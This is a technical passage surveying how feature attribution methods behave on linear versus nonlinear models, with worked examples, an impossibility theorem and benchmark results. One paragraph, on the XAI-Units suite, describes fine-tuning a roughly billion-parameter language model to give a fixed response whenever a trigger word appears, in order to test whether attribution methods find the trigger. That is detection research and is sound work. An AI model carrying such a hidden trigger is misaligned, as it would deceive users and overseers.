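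In the product, unlike in a linear model, the attribution to one feature also depends on the other feature's baseline value. Moving the baseline of $x_2$ from 0 to 1 changes the attributions from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0)$. The second feature now equals its baseline value, so the first receives the whole attribution.

### Exclusive-or

An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The earlier coin-flip example is of this kind: $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equal to 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and $y = x_1x_2$ is $-1$ exactly when they differ. The two features together determine $y$, but

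$$\mathrm{cov}[x_1, y] = E[x_1^2x_2] - E[x_1]E[y] = E[x_2] = 0,$$

and the same calculation gives zero for $x_2$.

A network that predicts $y$ perfectly therefore has the pattern $(0, 0)$, which assigns no importance to the only two features that matter. FIRM is also zero, because the average output is zero whatever the value of $x_1$. The linear test can't reveal this failure, because the best linear predictor of $y$ has weights of zero, so there is nothing to explain.

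The result depends on how we code the inputs. Martin and Haufe give this example with inputs of 0 or 1, but their claim that neither feature is informative without the other holds for inputs of 1 and $-1$. With 0 and 1, the product is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so each input carries some information by itself, and its covariance with the product is $1/8$.

At $(1, 1)$, the Shapley value of exclusive-or is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same as for the product and the average in the table. At $(1, -1)$, it is $(-0.5, -0.5)$. So $x_1 = 1$ gets a positive score when $x_2 = 1$ and a negative score when $x_2 = -1$. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, a given feature value always gets the same score. One can therefore discover that the features interact by comparing explanations for many inputs, but not from a single heatmap.

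PatternNet does better than the pattern of the whole model, because it works with the linear units inside the network. For these inputs, a ReLU network can compute the exclusive-or as

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) - 1.$$

At $(1, 1)$ the first hidden unit is active. Its pattern is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so PatternNet passes credit back to both features. At $(1, -1)$ the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is zero and neither unit is active, so the backward pass stops and both features get zero. In this example, dividing the network into linear units solves the problem at $(1, 1)$ but not at $(1, -1)$.

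### Switching

In some functions, one feature determines which of the others affects the output. Let $f(x) = x_1$ if $x_3 > 0$, and $f(x) = x_2$ otherwise. The output at $(3, 1, 2)$ is $x_1 = 3$ because $x_3$ is positive.

A small change in $x_3$ doesn't affect the output unless $x_3$ is exactly zero, so the gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$ and input times gradient returns $(3, 0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives the same answer, because $x_3$ is positive everywhere on the path except at the starting point. These scores add up to the output and are the same as those of the linear model $f(x) = x_1$. If we replace the jump with a steep ramp between $x_3 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0.01$, integrated gradients gives $x_3$ a score of 0.005.

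Occlusion returns $(3, 0, 2)$. Setting $x_3$ to zero turns the switch off, and the output drops from 3 to 1. The Shapley value is $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$, which credits the switch but also gives 0.5 to $x_2$, a feature the model does not use for this input. This is because $x_2$ affects the output while $x_3$ is missing. With a baseline of 0.1 for $x_3$, the switch would be on even at the baseline, and the Shapley value would be $(3, 0, 0)$. Whether the switch gets any credit depends on which side of the threshold we place its baseline, a choice that has no counterpart in a linear model.

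Attention in a transformer works like a soft version of this switch. Suppose that an attention layer reads from two tokens whose values are 3 and 1. It outputs $3a + 1(1 - a)$, with the attention weight

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is the difference between the two tokens' attention scores. At $z = 8$, $a$ is 0.9997 and the layer outputs almost exactly 3. The derivative with respect to $z$ is $2a(1 - a) \approx 0.0007$. The parts of the input that determine $z$ therefore get almost no gradient, although they are the reason that the layer read the first token. At $z = 0$, where the layer weights both tokens equally, the derivative is 0.5. The gradient is smallest when the layer has made the clearest choice. CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, gives no credit for the choice at any value of $z$.

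### Objects that move

A pattern has one entry per feature, averaged over the dataset. This suits brain recordings, where each electrode stays at the same place on the head, better than photographs, where an object such as a cat can appear anywhere in the image.

For example, suppose each image is a ring of 100 pixels, two of which are bright, with value 1, while the rest are 0. The bright pixels are next to each other in images with the object ($y = 1$) and apart in images without it ($y = 0$), with all positions equally likely. Each pixel is therefore bright in 2% of the images in each class, so its covariance with $y$ is zero and the pattern is blank. If the images without the object were completely dark instead, every entry of the pattern would be 0.02. The pattern would be uniformly grey and the same for every image.

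A small convolutional network solves the original task by sliding one filter over the strip:

$$f(x) = \max_j\, \max(0,\; x_j + x_{j+1} - 1).$$

One such function outputs 1 if an image contains an object, made of two neighbouring bright pixels, and 0 if not. When the object is present, the gradient is 1 at its two pixels and 0 everywhere else. The gradient therefore shows where the object is and the pattern of the whole model does not, although Kindermans and colleagues prefer the pattern for linear models.

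PatternNet avoids this failure too. Each hidden unit takes two neighbouring pixels as input, and its pattern, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is the same at every position. The backward pass goes through whichever unit has detected the object, so the pattern moves with the object. This works because convolutional layers apply the same filter everywhere. A unit in a dense layer has a separate weight for each position in the layer below, so its pattern averages over the positions of the objects in the training images. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the linear pattern's poor performance in the dense layers of VGG-16 to the ReLUs, but this averaging may be part of the reason.

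### An impossibility theorem

In each of these examples, at least one method did reasonably well. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than guessing on some basic questions about a model (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024).

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a distribution). "Linear" describes the method and not the model. It means that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each,

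$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

the method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. Together, the two conditions fix the scores for such a model: feature $j$ must get $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$.

Now suppose that a bank's model has this form, and that an applicant with $x_1 = 1$ wants to know whether raising $x_1$ a little would raise the output. The function of that feature could be any of these:

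| $f_1(x_1)$ | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Score | Effect of raising $x_1$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| $\min(2x_1, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| $\min(3x_1, 2 - x_1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |

Every complete and linear method gives the feature a score of 1 in all three cases, so the applicant can't use the score to decide what to do. Suppose the applicant answers "it rises" with probability $p$ after seeing a score of 1. The applicant is then right with probability $p$ for the first function and $1 - p$ for the third. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for a guess that ignored the explanation. Similarly, the theorem states that under any rule for drawing a conclusion from the scores, the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases add up to at most 1.

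The first assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions like the three above, which need only one bend and which a ReLU network can easily compute. The second is that the baseline does not lie entirely within the range that the question is about. If the question were about values of $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and the baseline were 0.9, the first function would give a score of 0.1 and the third $-0.1$, so the sign of the score would answer the question.

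If the model is linear, the score is $w_1(x_1 - x'_1)$, and dividing it by $x_1 - x'_1$ gives the slope everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose standard is how the output responds to a feature rather than the pattern, acknowledge that most attribution methods are right on linear models. A method can therefore answer the applicant's question correctly for every linear model and still be useless for a model with one bend.

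Like the negative results of Günther and colleagues, the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show that training is likely to produce such models. But anyone who relies on a high score needs evidence about trained networks, which good results on linear models don't provide.

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is 1, 0 and $-1$ for the three functions, which is enough to answer the applicant's question for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. At $x_1 = 1.1$ the three functions have the values 1.1, 1 and 0.9, so one extra evaluation is enough to answer the applicant's question. This often takes less computation than the attribution.

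### Attributing the output to interactions

One reply to the examples above is that they ask too much of a list with one number per feature. If features act together, the explanation can give scores to groups of features as well. For two features, the interaction is

$$f(x_1, x_2) - f(x_1, 0) - f(0, x_2) + f(0, 0),$$

which is what remains of the output after we account for the effect of each feature by itself. The same principle extends to larger groups. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, under modest assumptions, every continuous function has exactly one such decomposition for a given baseline. The Shapley value then divides each group's effect equally among its members.

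| Function and input | Shapley value | Separate effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ at $(1, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $0.5$, $0.5$ | none |
| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $1$, $1$ | $-1$ |
| $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $0$, $0$ | $1$ |
| Switch at $(3, 1, 2)$ | $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$ | $0$, $1$, $0$ | $x_1$ with $x_3$: $3$; $x_2$ with $x_3$: $-1$ |

The interactions distinguish the three functions that the Shapley value cannot tell apart. They also explain how the switch works. Without $x_3$, the output is $x_2 = 1$. Turning the switch on adds the 3 from $x_1$ and cancels the 1 from $x_2$.

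However, interaction methods have the same problem as the methods they improve on, because they agree on linear models and disagree elsewhere. The Shapley–Taylor index divides the output among groups of features up to a chosen size. Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe as its continuous counterpart, applies integrated gradients twice. On a linear model, both return $w_jx_j$ for each feature and no interactions. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the Shapley–Taylor index gives the pair the whole output of 1. Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0.5 and each feature 0.25, although neither feature has any effect while the other is zero.

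Integrated Hessians also requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Applied directly to $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, its formula gives an interaction of zero and attributes about 0.85 to each feature, for a total of 1.69 instead of 1. The network has to be smoothed first, and the results then describe the smoothed network instead of the original.

Scores for pairs can also miss what three features do together. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a function of three random bits that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two bits doesn't help predict the output. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair a score of $1/4$ or $-1/4$, which is a share of the effect of all three. Aghilar and colleagues state that the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair zero. This is correct if the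 index includes groups of three, but if it stops at pairs, its formula gives each pair $1/6$ or $-1/6$, because the scores must still add up to the change in output.

Aghilar and colleagues propose describing each feature by three numbers instead. They measure how much the prediction error falls when the feature is revealed by itself, in the context where it helps least, and in the context where it helps most. The smallest drop is the feature's unique contribution. Redundancy is the drop when the feature is revealed by itself minus the smallest drop, and synergy is the largest drop minus the drop when the feature is revealed by itself. For the three bits, this gives no unique contribution, no redundancy and a synergy of $1/2$, as it should. They also used the method on GPT-2, a small language model, to distinguish redundant attention heads from synergistic ones.

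The linear test is useful for this method. An example is the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ at $(1, 1)$, with a target of 1 and the squared error that Aghilar and colleagues use in their theorem. Revealing one feature lowers the error from 1 to 0.25, and then revealing the other lowers it to 0. Their definition therefore gives each feature a redundancy of 0.5, even though the function is linear and neither feature can replace the other. The redundancy comes from squaring the error and disappears with the absolute error.

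Two features can interact in different ways and still have the same interaction value. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an "or" function when both conditions hold with an "and" function when only the first holds. In the "or" case either feature could replace the other, while in the "and" case the second feature's absence has switched the first one off. With inputs spread evenly on both sides of the thresholds, the interaction is $-0.25$ in both cases. Oh therefore labels each feature by comparing its effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of all the other features. In a model of medical insurance costs, this comparison showed that smoking has a large effect by itself, and that the other features push this effect in opposite directions below and above a body mass index of 30. On real data, about half of the pairs of features with nearly identical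 SHAP values had different labels.

The labels can be wrong too. In the switch example, with the zero baseline as the only comparison, $x_2$ has an effect of 1 alone and 0 in context. Oh's rule labels such a feature redundant if the other features alone produce at least half of the effect it lost. Here they produce 3, so the rule labels $x_2$ redundant, but it is the switch that turns $x_2$ off, and $x_1$ only happens to be large.

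The most practical objection to interactions used to be the amount of computation they required. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of features. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the exact formula for one popular index needs the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. Recent methods reduce the computation by relying on most interactions being negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses interactions to study the fine-tuning of language models, found that only a small fraction of them were large. If only $K$ interactions among $n$ features matter, the computation needed by one algorithm grows like $nK\log n$. For 100 words and 50 interactions, $nK\log n$ is in the tens of thousands, compared with about $10^{30}$ subsets.

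Other methods fit decision trees to the model's outputs and compute interactions from the trees. A tree can represent an interaction only among features that it tests on the same branch, so its depth limits how many features an interaction can include. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reports that trees deeper than the usual 6 levels help when there are enough model outputs to train them.

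Another way to save work is to examine only pairs of features that already look important. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses a method based on gradients and attention to choose pieces of image and text, then estimates the interactions among those pieces. This shortcut could bring back the original problem, because the method might never choose a switch with almost no gradient.

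Adding interactions to an explanation doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem either. The bank's model is a sum of single-feature functions, so it has no interactions, whichever of the three functions it contains. An explanation that listed every interaction along with the separate effects would be identical in all three cases, and the applicant would still not know whether to raise $x_1$.

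## Whether success on linear tasks predicts success on nonlinear ones

An explanation method can be right for every linear model and wrong for a function with one bend, but worked examples don't show how often this matters for trained networks. Researchers can find out by scoring many methods on linear and nonlinear tasks, using artificial data with known right answers, and comparing the rankings. Several benchmarks include the scores needed for this comparison, although most were built for other purposes.

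### Three kinds of linear task

The phrase "linear task" covers three kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers explain a linear model, so they know both the function and the data exactly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues did this in their 2021 benchmark. In the second, researchers train a deep network on data that follow a linear rule, so they know the rule but not what the network has learned. If the network has picked up an accidental correlation with an irrelevant feature, a heatmap that shows this feature describes the network correctly but gets a lower score. In the third, researchers set a network's weights by hand, so they know how it works even if it has many layers and is nonlinear.

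The designs also tend to use different standards of correctness. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish a ground truth taken from the process that generated the data from one taken from the model's behaviour. They use the latter, defining the importance of a part of the input as the drop in the model's output when that part is removed. This is the formula for occlusion, so occlusion of the same parts gets a perfect score by definition. For the saturating function $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, the "true" importance of both features would be zero, because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. Measuring the model directly therefore removes the doubt about what the network has learned, but someone still has to choose how to define importance.

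### A clear reversal on tabular data

The plainest comparison comes from Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, who trained networks with the same architecture on three artificial datasets. Each has 20 features and three classes. The class is whichever of three scores is highest after the addition of some noise. In the linear task, each score is a weighted sum of the same five features. In one nonlinear task the scores are $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$, $x_2x_3 + x_4$ and $\cos(x_0 + x_1) + x_3^2$, and in the other they consist mainly of products such as $x_0x_1$. The remaining 14 or 15 features are pure noise. For each test case, Katakam calculated the right attributions from the score's formula and compared their order with the order each method gave. The average rank correlations were:

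| Method | Linear | Mixed nonlinear | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Input times gradient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

LIME ranks second on the linear task and last on both nonlinear tasks, while the other four methods keep the same order on all three. The linear task therefore predicted the relative order of every method except LIME. The rank correlation between the linear task and either nonlinear task is 0.4, and a random order would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

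LIME's other scores fell too. On the linear task, 92% of the features it ranked in the top five belonged there. On the task with products, 37% of the features it ranked in the top six belonged there, compared with 30% for random choice. A plausible cause is that LIME samples widely around the input. If $x_1$ is negative as often as positive in the samples, the effect of $x_0$ on $x_0x_1$ averages out to almost zero, and a linear fit misses it.

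This study has weaknesses. Katakam is the only author and invented AGOP-IxG, the method that comes first in every column. (It multiplies the gradient by a matrix computed from the gradients at all the training examples, which filters out directions that rarely matter.) The ground truth also comes from the scores' formulas rather than from the trained networks, which differ from those formulas. On the nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including those changed by noise, so they may really respond to some of the noise features. Classification also determines only the differences between the three scores, so adding the same function to all three can change every gradient without changing any prediction.

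On the nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed the right answer by multiplying each feature by the gradient of the true score. Input times gradient does the same calculation with the network's score and reaches only 0.40 and 0.43, so its entire shortfall comes from the difference between the network and the formula for the true score.

LIME's drop in score is harder to dismiss, because all five methods explained the same networks. The other methods' scores fell by between 0.09 and 0.19 from the linear task to the nonlinear ones, while LIME's fell by 0.34 and 0.47. But the result may not extend to other uses of LIME. When Katakam used the methods to rank features in two real datasets, on income and credit card default, they performed almost equally well, with LIME third on one dataset and first on the other.

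### Shapes hidden in noise

Wilming, Budding and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark around suppressor variables. They found that most methods could not distinguish suppressors from important features, and that pattern-based methods did best. Their data and model were linear, so the result might not have held for nonlinear ones.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to deep networks and nonlinear tasks. They generated grey images of 64 by 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. A classifier has to distinguish two classes in each of four tasks:

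- In the linear task, the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to a noisy background.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but multiply the background instead.
- In the moving task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the exclusive-or task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

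The three backgrounds are independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, and photographs from ImageNet. With independent noise, filter and pattern point the same way, so the weights are a good explanation even by the pattern standard. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels around a shape become suppressors, which a classifier can use to estimate and subtract the noise underneath the shape.

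Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a network of dense layers and a convolutional network, and applied sixteen explanation methods. They scored each heatmap by how much of its attribution fell on the shapes and by how far the rest would have to move to reach them. They also scored four baselines that ignore the classifier: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself.

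The smoothed background lowered scores in most cases, on both linear and nonlinear tasks. The difficulty with suppressors that earlier work found in linear models therefore also appears in deep networks. Good results on the linear task carried over less reliably. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on that task but poorly in most nonlinear settings, and they did worst when the shapes moved. However, they were the best methods on exclusive-or with the dense network.

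In every task except the one where the shapes move, Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as correct in every image, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. A single fixed map of the two shapes would therefore get a perfect score on three of the four tasks, regardless of the image or the classifier. PatternNet's patterns are averages over the training data, so they suit tasks where the correct pixels stay in the same place. Whether the correct pixels moved seems to have mattered more for these two methods than whether the task was linear.

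On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly all the explanation methods on the moving and exclusive-or tasks. It finds the shapes by their sharp outlines, so it would do just as well if the classifier had learned nothing. A high score on these images is therefore weak evidence that a method explains the classifier.

Passing a linear test with a few features doesn't guarantee passing one with thousands. LIME produced no sensible heatmaps of the 64-by-64 images, even for the linear classifier, but did better in a version of the benchmark with 8-by-8 images. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME recovers a linear function's weights in the limit of many samples. A linear fit to single pixels has 64 coefficients for the small images and 4,096 for the large ones, so a number of samples that is ample for the small images can be far too few for the large ones.

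The choice of network also mattered more on the nonlinear tasks. On the linear task, most methods scored about the same for all three classifiers. When the shapes moved, the same methods usually scored much better for the convolutional network than for the dense one, although both classified well. Permutation importance, for example, did well for the convolutional network in many settings and poorly for the dense network. The linear results alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

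These comparisons don't isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the researchers made the shapes stronger in harder tasks until the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. With independent noise, the shape's weight in the mixture was 0.03 in the linear task, 0.1 in the exclusive-or task and 0.575 in the moving task, which made the moving shapes much easier to see. A method's score could change between tasks because of this difference in strength alone.

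### Two remedies that come from linear models

Gjølbye and colleagues designed PatternLocal to keep the benefit of patterns when the model is nonlinear. It has three steps. LIME or a similar method first finds weights $w$ that approximate the whole network near the input. PatternLocal then computes $w \cdot x$ for the training examples and gives more influence to those near the input. Finally, it regresses each feature on $w \cdot x$, which gives

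$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_K[x,\, w \cdot x]}{\mathrm{var}_K[w \cdot x] + \lambda},$$

where $K$ indicates that nearby examples count more and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few of them. With equal influence for all examples and $\lambda = 0$, this is the formula for the pattern of a linear model.

Their illustration adds a suppressor to exclusive-or. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

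$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The class is the sign of $s_1s_2$, and a network can compute this product as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The gradient of the product is $(s_2,\, s_1,\, s_1 - s_2)$. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$ it is $(-1, 1, 2)$, so the weight on the suppressor $x_3$ is twice as large in magnitude as either of the others. Converting these weights with the covariances of the whole dataset gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, in which the suppressor's entry is zero.

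Gjølbye and colleagues state that this works for any weighting that depends only on distance. But their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting nearby examples more heavily changes those covariances. For Gaussian data and a Gaussian weighting with standard deviation $h$, the covariance matrix becomes $(\Sigma_x^{-1} + I/h^2)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $h = 10$ the result is $(-0.49, 0.49, 0.01)$, which is close enough. With $h = 1$ it is $(-0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, so the suppressor is rated as important as the features that carry the signal. As the neighbourhood narrows, PatternLocal's output approaches the weights it was supposed to correct.

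In the tests with tetromino images, PatternLocal beat all other methods on the exclusive-or task and on moving shapes with independent noise. With moving shapes on a smoothed background, it beat the other explanation methods but not the edge detectors. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the exclusive-or task, the scores of every method except PatternLocal got worse. This is the best evidence that an idea from linear models can help with nonlinear ones.

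However, they chose each method's settings by minimising the distance between its explanations and the right answer on a set of validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backprop had none. This tuning can't be done on real data, where the right answer is unknown, and the example above shows how much the width of the neighbourhood can matter.

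PatternLocal's advantage was also less clear on a second dataset, of brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the average distance that the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, so lower is better:

| Method | All attributions | Only attributions above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
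| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 |

PatternLocal does worse than the edge detector in one column but best of all the methods in the other. Gjølbye and colleagues reasonably argue that people look mainly at the brightest regions, but even with the threshold, integrated gradients puts a larger share of its attribution on the lesions than PatternLocal does.

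The other remedy changes the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* compared five ways of removing correlations, using the 8-by-8 tetromino images with smoothed noise and the same sixteen explanation methods. Partial regression, one of the five, replaces each feature with the part that the other features don't predict. In the study's two-feature linear problem, it is the only technique that removes the suppressor from the best classifier, but on the images it was one of the two weakest. Sphering, which leaves the suppressor some weight in the linear problem, was one of the three best on the images and raised the scores almost to the level for independent noise.

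The study attributes this partly to the number of features, and states that partial regression's success with two features does not hold for more. For linear predictors that is a mistake. Let $P = \Sigma_x^{-1}$. The part of feature $j$ that the others don't predict is $r_j = (Px)_j / P_{jj}$, and the best linear predictor has weights $w = P\,\mathrm{cov}[x, y]$. For centred data, its output is therefore

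$$w \cdot x = \sum_j P_{jj}\,\mathrm{cov}[x_j, y]\; r_j.$$

The weight on $r_j$ is zero whenever feature $j$ has no covariance with the target, however many features there are. In effect, partial regression builds the pattern into the data. Sphering replaces the features with $\Sigma_x^{-1/2}x$, which gives the weights $\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{cov}[x, y]$, halfway between the filter and the pattern.

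The poor result on images must have another cause. Smoothing makes each pixel almost perfectly predictable from its neighbours, so the remainders $r_j$ are tiny and a small error in the estimated covariances can swamp them. Nonlinearity could also contribute, since three of the four tasks are nonlinear. The study's main comparison averages over all four tasks, so it doesn't separate these causes. Whichever is responsible, anyone who chose a technique by its result on the linear problem would have chosen one of the worst.

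### Importance that follows brightness

The edge detectors' success suggests that heatmaps may sometimes reflect the image more than the network. *Feature salience* tested this using a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. Some networks trained on photographs with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, which made it a useful clue. Others trained with it on half the dogs and half the cats, and a third group trained without it.

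The two groups of networks learned different things. When the watermark stopped being informative, the first group's classification score (the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing) fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while the second group's stayed at 0.89. A good explanation should show which networks depended on the watermark.

The five methods in the study, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP, hardly distinguished networks for which the watermark had been a clue in training from those for which it had been equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the test image had the watermark, and about the average when it didn't. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while the difference in training between the two groups of networks accounted for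 only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks.

This experiment has no linear task, but a linear model predicts one of its results. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.9 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its weight is 3. Input times gradient gives it an attribution of 2.7. If we reverse the scale, so that 0 is white, the same pixel has the value 0.1, and a model that makes the same predictions has the weight $-3$. The attribution is now $-0.3$, which is much smaller in magnitude, even though the picture and the predictions are the same.

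Reversing the scale had a similar effect on the deep networks. The version of SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. DeConvNet, which doesn't multiply by the input, still highlighted the watermark, as the linear model predicts. The other version of LRP is an exception, because it uses the input values but still highlighted the watermark.

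The study may underestimate what the heatmaps contain, because it used absolute values, which hide the sign of each score. The watermark should get a positive score for "dog" if the network uses it as evidence for that class, but might get scores of both signs if the network only subtracts it. However, many users also look only at how bright a region of the heatmap is.

### Networks built by hand

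When researchers set the weights themselves, they can rule out the possibility that the network learned something unexpected. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply this idea in the manner of unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for single parts of a program. Each test pairs artificial data with a network built to show one kind of behaviour. A linear function is the simplest. In the others, one feature cancels another's effect ("conflict"), a yes-or-no feature changes another's weight ("switch"), the output depends on a feature being zero, or the output is a logical "and". The mean squared errors were:

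| Method | Linear | Conflict | Switch | Meaningful zero | And |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 11.9 | 0.094 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.064 |
| LIME with lasso | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.058 |

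Six of the seven methods have no error on the linear model, so their results there can't predict how they differ on nonlinear tasks. The seventh, LIME with a lasso penalty, has an error because the penalty shrinks the coefficients slightly. Yet it does better than ordinary LIME on conflicts, switches and "and", so anyone choosing between the two by their linear results would have picked the worse one for all three.

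KernelSHAP and the sampling method both estimate Shapley values, but on "and" KernelSHAP's error is 0.355 and the sampling method's is 0.010. KernelSHAP fits a linear function to the model's outputs for various sets of features. If the model is linear, the fit is perfect, and any sample with enough different sets gives the exact Shapley values. The linear test therefore can't show whether KernelSHAP is using too few samples for a nonlinear model.

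Some of the errors may be disagreements about the right answer. Lee and colleagues derive that answer by replacing features with a baseline value, usually zero, and the Shapley value often gives a switch some credit that other methods don't. The size of an error can also depend on how they built the network. For a logical "or", input times gradient has an error of 3.29 on the hand-built network but only 0.07 on a network trained for the same task, even though the trained network's outputs are also almost perfect. The inputs are always $1$ or $-1$, so two networks can give the same outputs on all of them and still have very different slopes.

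The suite also revealed a programming error in Captum, a widely used software library. One test applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, to a linear layer. Some features raise all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so DeepLIFT should give these features no importance. Captum's version gave them a lot, because it applied a correction at the wrong stage. DeepLIFT had no error on the linear model, and the fault appeared once the test added a softmax.

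In a larger test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. A correct explanation should attribute the response to that word. In the version of the model that responded to the trigger most reliably, the share of attribution on the trigger word was 1.00 for removing one word at a time, 0.67 for Shapley values by sampling, 0.37 for LIME, 0.14 for KernelSHAP and 0.04 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients had been perfect on the linear model and on most of the small nonlinear ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it did poorly here because its path from the baseline to the input passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

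Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 networks by hand to recognise particular groups of atoms in real molecules. The networks pass messages between neighbouring atoms, and the largest has seven message-passing layers. They made no mistakes in tests on millions of molecules. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as deleting the atom, so zero is a natural baseline for integrated gradients, which removes one of the usual doubts about that method. The correct explanation ranks every atom in the group above every other atom.

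None of the 14 models is linear, but they show how methods that are exact on linear models perform on nonlinear ones. Gradient-based methods and sampled Shapley values did much better than two methods designed specifically for this type of network, which did little better than chance on most groups. Integrated gradients did best overall, but in one molecule it ranked a carbon atom outside the group above part of the group itself.

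Matuszek and colleagues also built two versions of each network, one whose final step takes the maximum over all atoms and one whose final step combines the atoms using products. Both versions classify every test molecule correctly, but integrated gradients gave perfect rankings for more groups with the product version. They then used what they learned from the method's failures to build a network that still detects its group of atoms reliably but makes integrated gradients spread its attribution over the whole molecule. A linear function can't reveal this weakness, because integrated gradients gives the same attributions for a linear function however a network computes it.

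### A better sequence of tests

These experiments suggest that a sequence of tests should start with a linear model and a stated question, so that there is a right answer. Researchers can then change one thing at a time: make independent noise correlated, keep the weights and change the covariances, or reverse the scale of a feature. Correlated noise and reversed scales both revealed faults in deep networks that also occur in a linear model.

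Tests should then use the same linear function in other forms, such as several linear layers or a pair of ReLUs, and with thousands of features instead of two. This would reveal the trouble that PatternNet has with stacked layers and LIME has with large images, and the right answer would still be easy to calculate.

After linear models, the next test uses hand-built nonlinear networks. Each network has one behaviour, and each function is built in at least two ways. If a method fails on only one version of a function, the cause is how the method handles that network's internal workings or its outputs between the tested inputs.

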